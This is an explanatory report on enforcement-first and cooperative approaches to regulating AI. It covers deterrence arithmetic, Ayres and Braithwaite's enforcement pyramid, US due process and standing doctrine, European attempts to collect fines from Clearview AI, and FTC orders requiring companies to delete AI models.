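# Enforcement-first and cooperative approaches to governing AI systems

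## Enforcement and cooperation: the two approaches and the legal terms they use

Governments have two broad ways to control how companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Under an enforcement-first approach, officials govern mainly by orders and penalties. They fine a company, order it to delete a model or withdraw it from sale, or act against a system whose owner ignores the rules, and any agreement comes afterwards. Under a cooperative approach, officials and companies negotiate standards, test models together and keep talking, while the officials hold sanctions back or have none. Both approaches are much older than AI. Mine inspectors, tax offices and water boards argued over them for decades, and much of the theory lawyers now apply to AI comes from those fields.

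Few governments use only one of the two approaches. *The AI Regulatory Pyramid* (Lobel, 2025) describes AI governance as a range from softer to harder and from collaborative to adversarial, with the mix varying by context. A consent order, for instance, combines negotiation and enforcement because it is a binding order that a company accepts in settlement, without a trial of the facts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) was negotiated, but it is backed by a regulator that can impose fines. The approaches still differ in which tool officials use first and in what happens to a company that refuses to talk.

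### Company, model or system

Both approaches usually target the company that builds or uses the AI. Officials can fine the company or ask it for a voluntary commitment.

A government can also act on the model itself. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. "Seizure" here covers orders to delete the weights, take the model off the market or switch it off, because each deprives the owner of the model's use even though nothing is physically taken. The cooperative counterpart is shared testing of the model before release.

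Some writers would also treat the AI system itself as an actor. A government could then pursue and disable the system, or offer it legal rights in the hope that it would behave well. AI systems have no such status in law today.

A company does not fully control how its model behaves, for a technical reason that Hadfield and Clark (2026) explain in *Regulatory Markets* (Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic). An engineer designs an engine to behave in a known way, but in machine learning people write the learning procedure and supply the data, and the procedure produces the software that customers use. Its behaviour can depart from what the designers intended, and customers put it to uses that nobody tested. A fine changes what managers want to do but does not give them the knowledge to make the model do it.

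Hadfield and Clark argue that this creates a problem for each approach. Legislators are slow to turn legal commands into technical requirements, which hampers enforcement. If industry writes the requirements instead, private firms make choices about values that voters should control. They propose an approach between the two, in which governments would set the outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

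### When a penalty deters

The case for enforcement starts from a piece of arithmetic. Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *F* the penalty and *p* the probability that the company ends up paying it. A company that cares only about money will obey when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a company can gain €50 million by breaking a rule and faces a 10% chance of a penalty. A fine of €400 million has an expected cost of only €40 million, so the company breaks the rule and comes out €10 million ahead on average. The fine must exceed €500 million to deter the company, because at €500 million the expected cost only equals the gain.

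Better detection can deter a breach as well as a bigger fine can. If a breach is worth €50 million to a company and the chance of a penalty is 50%, any fine above €100 million is enough. If the law caps the fine at €200 million, the chance of a penalty must exceed 25% for any fine to deter. To impose a penalty, the regulator has to discover the breach, prove it, win any appeal and collect the money. If each of these four steps succeeds 60% of the time, the overall chance is about 13%. If the company is abroad and has nothing the regulator can reach, the chance of collecting may be close to zero, and then the size of the fine hardly matters.

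Having the model deleted adds little deterrence to a fine, because both depend on the same low odds of catching the company. Even if deletion wipes out the whole €50 million gain whenever the regulator catches the company, the fine must still exceed €450 million to deter it, because nine times out of ten the company is not caught and keeps everything. Deletion has other uses, such as stopping an ongoing harm.

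The formula also leaves out a good deal. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and managers do not always weigh gains against losses. The maximum in the statute is not the right value for *F* either. *Responsive Regulation*, by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, still frames the debate. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that companies discount any sanction that politicians and courts would not, in practice, let an agency impose. They also report economists' warning that stricter rules can backfire. A stricter rule costs more to obey, which raises the gain from disobeying, and past some point more companies risk the penalty.

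### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite argued against both the view that companies obey only when they fear punishment and the view that gentle persuasion works. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors in coal mining, the drug industry and nursing homes. He had concluded that each view accurately described some people, and that both often described the same person at different times. A nursing home manager might do something costly that no inspector would have enforced, because it was the law or because it was good for the residents, and then cut corners the next month.

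If that is right, persuasion and punishment each fail when used alone. When companies are focused on making money, they exploit a regulator that only persuades. Relying mostly on punishment insults people who meant to comply, and it teaches an industry to hunt for loopholes, which the government then plugs with ever more detailed rules. The regulator also spends its budget in court. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate from the wartime US price-control office that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. The figures are one official's impression, but they illustrate that much of the value of punishment lies in reassuring the 75% that evaders won't get away with it.

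The political scientist John Scholz had used game theory to reach a similar conclusion without assuming any goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his example, a hypothetical case of sulphur pollution. Each cell shows how much sulphur the firm removes in a year and its costs for that year.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies in good faith** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
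| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Evading saves the firm $1 million and enforcing to the letter gets the regulator 25 more tons, regardless of what the other does. If they meet only once, both take the selfish option and end up with 75 tons and $3 million, which is worse for both than the 100 tons and $2 million they would get by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

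Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation. The regulator can play tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the firm does, punishing it when it cheats, and forgiving it as soon as it returns to compliance. Suppose a firm that cheats now saves $1 million this year but pays an extra $1 million in every later year in which it keeps cheating. Cheating is then unprofitable if the firm gives next year more than half the weight of this year. Leaving aside interest rates, this condition holds if the firm thinks it will more likely than not face the regulator again next year.

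Tit-for-tat gives a regulator only two responses, and Ayres and Braithwaite wanted more. Their enforcement pyramid arranges sanctions by severity and is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves up each time a step fails: a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. They also describe a pyramid for whole industries, in which a government can let an industry regulate itself while making clear that it will impose its own rules if self-regulation goes badly.

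The severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid are meant to make persuasion at the bottom work. A manager who knows that refusal leads step by step to the loss of the licence has a reason to settle the matter early and informally. Escalation also removes the incentive to stall, since under a flat penalty a firm can delay its costs by dragging out negotiations without facing a larger penalty. Braithwaite warns in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that removing the top of the pyramid leaves less room for persuasion.

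Having only the harshest penalty, with nothing intermediate, is nearly as bad. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. The public would not accept that penalty for an ordinary offence, and the station knows it, so the regulator has no usable threat. Very harsh laws can therefore produce very little regulation. An agency whose only power is to shut down an AI model would be in the same position.

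The evidence for this strategy is thinner than its influence suggests. A survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had huge powers but hardly ever used them and relied on conversation instead. Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns", but admitted that the survey could not measure whether they achieved more than others. It therefore shows that strong powers and a conversational approach go together, but not whether the combination works. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) puts forward the hypothesis that the strategy succeeds only where regulators can keep the law in line with what the people under it think is right. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, concedes that holding a severe sanction in reserve costs money and requires real state capacity.

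### Three objections to the pyramid

The objection Ayres and Braithwaite took most seriously was regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. In the Australian survey, agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, all in one industry, through the same inspectors, many of whom had come from that industry. The theory of repeated games predicts this pattern, but capture would also produce it. Oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, takes place under much the same conditions, with a handful of developers and a small pool of experts who move between them and government.

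Rotating inspectors reduces capture but ends the long relationship that tit-for-tat relies on. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a third player, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. Companies might capture this group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite say rival groups should be ready to replace it. They acknowledge that the proposal fails where the third player lacks information and power. Few outside groups know as much about an AI model as its developer does. In the United States, constitutional limits on standing would also restrict the group's right to sue.

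Another objection is that tit-for-tat depends on repeated dealings, and some offenders will never deal with the regulator again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a calculating firm of this kind. They reply that automatic punishment is too expensive for all but the most serious offences, so for lesser ones the state may still do better by asking for voluntary repair and getting it from willing offenders. This advice is sensible for customs fraud, but it is not much help against a company that has already taken its gain and keeps no office, licence or assets in the regulator's territory, because the regulator has no future dealings with it and no stronger sanction to escalate to.

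Climbing also takes time, which is perhaps the most serious difficulty for AI. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later sanction can recall the copies, and a large enough accident would make later forgiveness pointless. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that when no threat will move an offender, or an offence is too lucrative to deter, the regulator should give up on deterrence and incapacitate the offender, meaning take away its ability to act. *Responsive Regulation*, a summary on Braithwaite's website that shares the book's title, describes a presumption in favour of the lower steps. Because a presumption can be overridden, the theory allows a regulator to start near the top when the danger is grave. But it offers no test for recognising such a case in advance, when the harm is still a forecast and the company disputes it.

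Ayres and Braithwaite rely partly on the law to limit that risk of abuse. They want independent courts to hear appeals against regulators, and they want statutes to cap every sanction.

### Due process: a hearing before or after

Due process is the procedure that a government owes people before or soon after it takes something from them: chiefly notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decision. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution imposes it on the federal government whenever officials deprive someone of life, liberty or property. How much process is enough varies with the case. American courts usually work it out with three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints:

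1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far further safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the further safeguards.

George Eldridge received disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical file and wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough. The payments stopped. He could then have asked for a full hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that the hearing had to come before the payments ended, as the Court had already required for welfare payments.

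Eldridge lost. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, so a wrongful cut would probably do less damage before a hearing. The decision normally relied on routine medical reports, and a live hearing would add little to those. Eldridge had also seen the reasons and had a chance to answer in writing. Hearings for everyone before any cut would have cost a great deal. Due process requires a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and in this case a hearing after the cut met that requirement.

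Before seizing property, officials often have to notify the owner and hold a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993) concerned a house in Hawaii where police had found about 89 pounds of marijuana. Four and a half years after the search, federal officials seized the house without warning its owner, using a warrant from a magistrate who had heard only the government's side. The Court ruled that the owner should have had notice and a hearing first. It reasoned that a person's interest in their home is important, that hearing only one side makes errors more likely, and that the government stood to profit from the seizure. It also saw no urgency, since the house could not be moved.

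The Court had earlier let officials seize a yacht without notice, because an owner warned in advance could have sailed it off or hidden it, and in *Good* it left that ruling in place. It also mentioned older cases that allowed the government to seize property immediately in wartime or to seize contaminated food. To seize a house without notice, though, the government must show that milder measures, such as a restraining order, would not be enough.

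Whether an AI model is more like the house or the yacht depends on who owns it. The weights are a file, which is easier to hide than any boat, and that argues for acting first when the owner is anonymous or likely to copy the model and disappear. But a large company that serves its model to paying customers from known data centres is unlikely to vanish, and an order to pause the service might protect the public while a court hears both sides. The Eldridge factors also come out differently for such a company than they did for Eldridge, who could have recovered his missed payments. A developer whose main product is shut down for six months cannot recover the customers who left, and whether a model is dangerous is far more open to dispute than most questions in a medical file. However, the harm from waiting may also be much greater than a few months of mistaken benefits.

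According to EBSCO's *Procedural due process*, an enforcement agency can sometimes make the first decision itself, provided that a neutral adjudicator can later rehear the whole case, including the facts. The Mathews factors are American law. European authorities must give companies a right to be heard under their own rules, and, as in the United States, the usefulness of a hearing can depend on when it takes place.

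### Standing and legal personality

A right to a fair procedure is of little use to someone who cannot get into court. In US federal courts, a claimant needs standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Nixon Peabody's *Supreme Court Decision on Mifepristone Does Not Address FDA's Regulatory Approval Authority* (2024), a law firm's note, lists three requirements for standing. The claimant must have suffered an injury or be likely to suffer one, the defendant must be its likely cause, and the court order the claimant seeks must be likely to put it right, which lawyers call redress.

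A company that a regulator fines or orders to delete a model easily meets all three requirements. The hard cases involve people the government has not regulated. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups and doctors who opposed abortion, and who neither prescribed nor used the abortion pill mifepristone, challenged the drug regulator's decision to loosen its rules on the pill. The justices unanimously threw the case out because sincere moral or policy objections are not an injury. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), someone who challenges the regulation of somebody else must show that third parties have reacted or will react in predictable ways that harm the claimant.

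Fuel producers managed to show this a year later, in a challenge to federal approval of Californian rules that made carmakers build more electric cars. ELR's *Diamond Alternative Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) records California's reply that a victory for the producers would redress nothing, because demand for electric cars was rising so fast that carmakers would not change course. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the producers had standing. According to Pilchen and Bunger's *Supreme Court Clarifies Standing for Regulatory Challenges* (2025), courts may draw commonsense inferences about how regulated companies will behave.

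These two decisions suggest a rough distinction for AI cases. If the government orders a developer to withdraw a model, a business that depends on the model can point to a predictable loss. An organisation that simply thinks the order unwise, or thinks the government should have issued an order when it did not, has a much harder time showing such a loss.

People often confuse standing with legal personality, which is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Human beings and companies have legal personality, but AI systems do not. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine had it and could therefore sue in its own name, but lost because it lacked standing. Being named in a lawsuit does not prove legal personality. In the Hawaiian case, the government sued the property itself, as is common in forfeiture law, so the named defendant was a house and its land. The rights belonged to James Good,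 who filed a claim and whom the officials should have heard.

For now, when a model is under a deletion order, the right to a hearing belongs to its owner, as it does with a house. If a legislature gave AI systems legal personality, a system could hold a legal claim, but it would still have to show that it had itself been injured, that the defendant caused the injury, and that a court could remedy it.

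## Clearview AI: European fines against a company outside Europe

Clearview AI is a New York company that sells a search engine for faces. Since 2022, four data protection authorities in the European Union have fined it a total of €95.7 million, and the British regulator has fined it £7.5 million. Clearview appears to have paid none of these fines, so its case is a good test of what penalties can achieve against a company outside the regulators' reach.

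Clearview's software crawls the public internet, including social media, news sites and mugshot pages, and copies photographs of people. A machine-learning algorithm turns each face into a vector, a string of numbers that describes its geometry, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors. A police officer who uploads a photograph of a stranger gets back the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the person's name, as well as the personal relationships and political and religious affiliations that Circuit Judge Hamilton (2026) mentions in *In re Clearview AI*, a US appeals court ruling.

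### Why the authorities found it unlawful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data and has stricter rules for biometric data, such as face vectors. Clearview never asked anyone in its database for consent. A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interest" instead, but the Dutch authority held that Clearview's business interests did not qualify, according to *Netherlands* (2024), the Library of Congress' summary of the decision. The authority also found that Clearview had not told people it held their data and had not answered two requests for access. The French, Italian and Greek authorities also found that Clearview had no legal basis, and the UK regulator fined it under the British version of the GDPR.

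The GDPR can apply to a company with no presence in Europe if it monitors the behaviour of people there. Clearview's main defence has been that it does no such monitoring.

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Attempts to collect failed |
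| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Attempts to collect failed |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | No reported payment |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | No reported payment |

The evidence that Clearview has not paid its fines is strongest for France and Greece. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported in *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) that regulators in both countries could not get the company to pay. For Italy and the Netherlands, the evidence is mostly that no payment has been reported. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview was ignoring the EU authorities and had not challenged their decisions.

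In October 2022 the French authority also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it held. Clearview had two months to prove that it had complied, and sent nothing. *Facial recognition* (2023), the authority's notice published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, gives this as the reason for the second French penalty. The penalty of €5.2 million equals 52 days at the €100,000 a day that the authority had threatened. It is often misreported; SecurityWeek, for example, described it as a punishment for not paying the first penalty.

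Clearview's lawyer called the Dutch fine unenforceable and said it lacked due process, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The complaint about due process is weak, because Clearview could have objected to the decision and then gone to court. It filed no objection and so lost its right to appeal. The claim that the fine is unenforceable is stronger, since the Dutch authority has not yet collected any money from Clearview.

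### Collecting a fine across borders

An authority trying to collect a fine first looks for company assets that its state can seize at home, but Clearview says it has no place of business and no customers in the EU. The GDPR tries to close this gap by requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative in the Union, though a company that ignores fines can ignore this requirement too. Clearview appointed no representative, and the Dutch authority counted this as another violation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

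The authority could then try the American courts. Most US states have adopted one of two uniform acts under which courts recognise foreign money judgments, but neither act covers fines and penalties, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. The law firm Hinshaw writes in *GDPR and the Uniform Foreign Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* that a judge may still recognise such a judgment out of comity, the respect that courts of one country show to those of another, but that this is unpredictable. *Privacy across borders*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, states that a US court would not enforce GDPR fines because they are penal.

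European authorities have been looking for a way around this. The EDPB's *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024) focused on their legal options for collecting fines in the United States. The board was still studying the question two years after the first fines, which suggests that nobody had a ready answer. Kastlova's *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation*, completed for the board in September 2025, looked for lessons in how consumer and competition agencies work together across borders. A treaty or similar agreement would solve the problem directly, since states do enforce each other's penalties when they have agreed to. Europeans who win damages at home may also have a better chance of collecting in New York than their regulators do, because the American rule against enforcing foreign penalties does not cover individuals who seek compensation.

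Even if an American court agreed to enforce the European fines, there might be little to collect. A retired federal judge who mediated between Clearview and its American opponents attested that the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars", which is roughly what the European fines total.

Clearview may also be unable to comply reliably with deletion orders, because a scraped photograph comes with a web link but usually no home address to show whether the person lives in France. Even if it deleted the right faces, its crawlers would collect them again unless it kept a record to recognise and exclude them. A regulator without access to the company's servers would have to rely on its account of what it had deleted, and deletion is hard to verify even when a company cooperates. Clearview has also used the breadth of such orders to argue against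 them. In its British appeal, it claims that having to delete UK residents' data would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. If that is right, an order protecting one country's residents would in effect shut down a service that police forces use in another.

### The British case on jurisdiction

The UK is the only European country in which Clearview has challenged its fine. In October 2023 it won before the First-tier Tribunal, the lowest level of the appeal system. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was sufficiently linked to people in Britain, but held that the law did not cover it because the company's clients were foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The regulator therefore had no power to issue the fine or the accompanying order.

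The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) read the exclusion narrowly, as protecting activities that EU member states kept under their own control. Selling to foreign police does not by itself bring a private company within the exclusion. They read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for later use, with no human watching. The law also applies to a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

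Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), relying on a filing by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, lists three questions the court must decide: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether services to foreign states are exempt. The charity says Clearview loses the whole appeal if the answer to the first is yes. Clearview replies that it only captures and organises images, and that the law applies only to companies that do the monitoring themselves. The regulator quotes Clearview's marketing, which offers "intelligence about human activities and behavioral trends".

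The court had published no judgment by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which, four and a half years after the fine, has yet to decide whether the company broke the law. If the regulator wins there too, it will still have to collect the fine from a company in New York. The ruling on jurisdiction may matter more for other foreign companies that scrape images of British faces and, unlike Clearview, have offices or customers in the country.

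### Going after directors and customers

Because Clearview is out of reach, regulators and campaigners have turned to people they may be able to reach. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. NL Times quotes him as saying that directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the authority also warned Dutch organisations buying access to Clearview that they could expect "hefty fines". The threat to buyers is much easier to carry out because they have bank accounts in the Netherlands.

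On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its executives. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. According to noyb, a criminal case would let prosecutors pursue managers personally and use EU-wide procedures, and the managers could face prison. Prosecutors will decide whether to bring charges. noyb says the executives would be at risk "in particular if traveling to Europe", so the main effect on a manager who stays in the United States might be having to avoid Europe.

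### Two settlements in the United States

Clearview's American opponents could sue in courts with jurisdiction over the company, and they had a stronger statute. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act allows people to claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In January 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million, which 225,000 successful claims at $1,000 each would equal.

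The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) settled its Illinois lawsuit in May 2022, the same month as the British fine. A permanent injunction bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act, and the company had to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview had once sold to private businesses, including the department store chain Macy's. Hamilton writes that since the settlement, if not earlier, it has served only federal and state agencies and their contractors. The settlement left the database in place, and police can still search it. Hamilton concedes that the injunction may not have given Illinois residents complete relief. But it limited who could buy the product, and an American judge can punish Clearview for breaching it.

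The other settlement went worse and put no new limits on Clearview's business. It resolved several class actions, brought together before one federal court in Chicago, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. A first round of talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in the second round the two sides agreed on a share of the company instead. If Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, which the lawyers estimated at about $52 million. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue earned since the court's final approval.

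None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them. Two class members, represented by the advocacy group Public Citizen, objected that the payout depended on Clearview continuing and expanding the invasion of privacy they had sued over. They quoted the phrase "transforming victims into shareholders" from a law review comment. A coalition of state attorneys general also opposed the deal. The deal's defenders answered that a trial might have bankrupted Clearview and left the class with nothing, a risk that some of the original representatives' lawyers had apparently been willing to take.

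The district court approved the settlement in March 2025, but the federal appeals court in Chicago threw it out on 13 July 2026 because nobody had negotiated solely for the class members due the fewest shares. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. That ground is narrower than the rebuke to lawyers in search of a big payday that Bilyk (2026) describes in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed*. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with paying a class in equity or with not requiring Clearview to change its conduct, so a revised deal could keep both features. The case is back in the district court, and class members have received nothing from the deal.

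### Did the fines keep Clearview out of Europe?

Clearview says it has no European customers, which is worth something even if no authority ever collects a fine. This is the best reply to the deterrence condition, which predicts that penalties fail when authorities cannot enforce them, since a company that expects never to pay has no reason to obey. Lack of demand is probably not what keeps Clearview away, because European police seem interested in the technology. In 2024 Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police use similar face databases.

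The timing makes it hard to credit the fines for Clearview's absence from the EU, however. Fortune (2021) reported that Clearview was already claiming not to operate there in May 2021, when noyb, Privacy International and other groups filed their complaints. The first fine came nine months later. The law itself, the early investigations and the bad publicity are more likely reasons. The fines may still help to keep Clearview out. If it opened an office in Paris or invoiced a Dutch police force, it would create assets that the authorities could seize towards the nearly €96 million it already owes. Any European contract would have to be worth that risk, and the buyer would risk a fine as well.

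But the authorities also objected to the collection of Europeans' faces, and there is no sign that the fines slowed it. In its May 2024 decision, the Dutch authority put the database at more than 30 billion photographs and noted that Clearview had carried on despite the earlier sanctions. By October 2025 the company was claiming more than 60 billion.

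## Orders to delete AI models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy AI models because of how the companies obtained or used personal data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means handing over the profits of a wrong, but here a company must delete both the wrongly obtained data and the models it built from that data. The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, and *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least nine later settlements that include it. The FTC's main legal basis for the remedy is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

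### Four orders, from Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that wanted to predict American voters' personalities from their Facebook activity. In 2014 its partner Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher, ran an app that paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook profiles. He used the answers to train an algorithm that inferred someone's personality from the pages they had "liked". About 250,000 people used the app, which also collected the profiles of 50 to 65 million of their friends. The algorithm could score those friends' personalities without surveying them.

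At first, half of the people surveyed refused to share their profiles. The app then began promising not to download "your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected Facebook user IDs, which lead directly to a person's profile. Commissioner Phillips found this promise deceptive in *Opinion of the Commission* (2019). The FTC's *Final Order*, issued on 25 November 2019, required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do this, and 30 days to confirm it under oath.

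Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and it used some customers' photos to develop its own face recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on. But the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 most users could not turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, Everalbum had 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly with photos or other biometric data from the app's users. The order imposed no fine. According to the law firm Weil (2021), the app had already closed in August 2020, but the company continued under the name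 Paravision.

The next order involved WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which owned Kurbo, a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and kept it for too long. In March 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. They also had 90 days to destroy any models built from the children's data, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any models on the data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) predicted that model deletion might become a standard term of FTC settlements, whether or not the case was mainly about models.

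Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, bought face recognition software from two outside vendors and used it to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the chain had used the system unfairly, because it had not tested the system's accuracy before introducing it, tracked false matches or trained staff properly. The system matched a Black woman to a picture that staff had labelled "a white lady with blonde hair", and an employee stopped and searched a child because of another false match. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for five years. It also had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to tell every third party that had received the images to do the same.

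Lee points out that the FTC accused Rite Aid of misusing the software, not of collecting the images illegally. But the deletion order covered models built from the images, which might not include the vendors' model that had produced the false matches. The order could therefore destroy a harmless model and leave the harmful one in place, although the five-year ban stopped Rite Aid from using it.

### The argument for deleting the model

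The case for deletion is simple enough to set out in steps:

1. Training transfers much of the value of the data into the model.
2. A company that deletes the data but keeps the model therefore keeps most of what it gained.
3. If companies can keep the gain, it pays to take data without permission.
4. An order should therefore take away the model too.

The Cambridge Analytica case illustrates how a model can retain the value of its training data. Once Kogan's algorithm had learned which "likes" went with which personality, anyone who held it could apply it to new people without the survey answers. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner at the time of the Everalbum settlement, complained that the agency had previously let offenders keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data" (quoted in Gesser, Rubin and Gressel).

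Deletion also suited the FTC because the agency had little power to make companies pay. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the agency's power to seek injunctions did not allow it to recover past profits. The law scholar Margot Kaminski suggested in the review journal Jotwell in 2025 that commissioners may have been building a replacement for the tools they had lost. Deletion is also useful in privacy cases because an agency can order it without putting a dollar figure on the harm, which is notoriously hard to do.

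However, low odds of detection weaken deletion as a deterrent, just as they weaken fines. Suppose a model costs $10 million to build and would earn $50 million. The project would lose money on average only if the chance of the FTC having the model deleted before it earned anything exceeded 80%, because a 20% chance of earning $50 million covers the cost of building it. Real orders deter even less, because they usually arrive after the model has been earning for years, and deletion does not recover those earnings. The better reasons for deletion are that it is unfair for the company to keep profiting from the model, and that some models cause further harm every time someone uses them.

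### Lawful value and large models

These orders usually cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the tainted data. According to Kaminski, Wilf-Townsend (2025) calls this a "no bad bytes" rule in *The Deletion Remedy*. If even a small part of the training data is unlawful, the company loses the whole model, however much of its value came from elsewhere. The rule made little difference for Kogan's algorithm, which came entirely from the Facebook project, but it matters a great deal for a large language model trained on much of the public internet, because any one source may account for a tiny fraction of what the model can do. Wilf-Townsend argues that disgorgement does not justify deletion in such cases, since it is supposed to remove only the gain from the wrong.

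He would have courts ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If the share is small, deletion might still be right, depending on how culpable the company was, how much hardship each side would bear, and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski objects that measuring the share would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion was meant to avoid. She has a point, but a court could set a rough threshold without a precise valuation, since a face recognition model trained mainly on one app's photos is easy to distinguish from a chatbot trained on billions of documents that include a few thousand of those photos.

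Deletion can also harm the wrong people. Many businesses build products on models that others developed, and they may not know where the training data came from. If a regulator orders the underlying model destroyed, their products may stop working, while the firm that took the data may be elsewhere in the supply chain and lose little. For cases like Rite Aid's, in which the harm comes from using a system, Lee prefers the comparison with product recalls. A recall requires proof that the product is dangerous, but not that its maker did anything wrong. It can range from a warning label or a repair to a halt in production with refunds. Recalls therefore resemble the enforcement pyramid, whereas a deletion order on its own has no milder steps.

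### Removing only the data's influence

If only part of the training data is the problem, one compromise is to remove that part's influence and keep the rest of the model. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), by Achille, Kearns and other researchers at Amazon's cloud business, compares several ways of doing this.

Retraining the model from scratch without the tainted data is the most certain way to remove that data's influence. But retraining a large model is very expensive, and the new version may behave differently enough to break products built on the old one. In machine unlearning, which is cheaper, engineers estimate how the data changed the model and adjust the weights to reverse the change. Nobody can compute that influence exactly in a large network, so unlearning offers at best a high probability that little of it remains.

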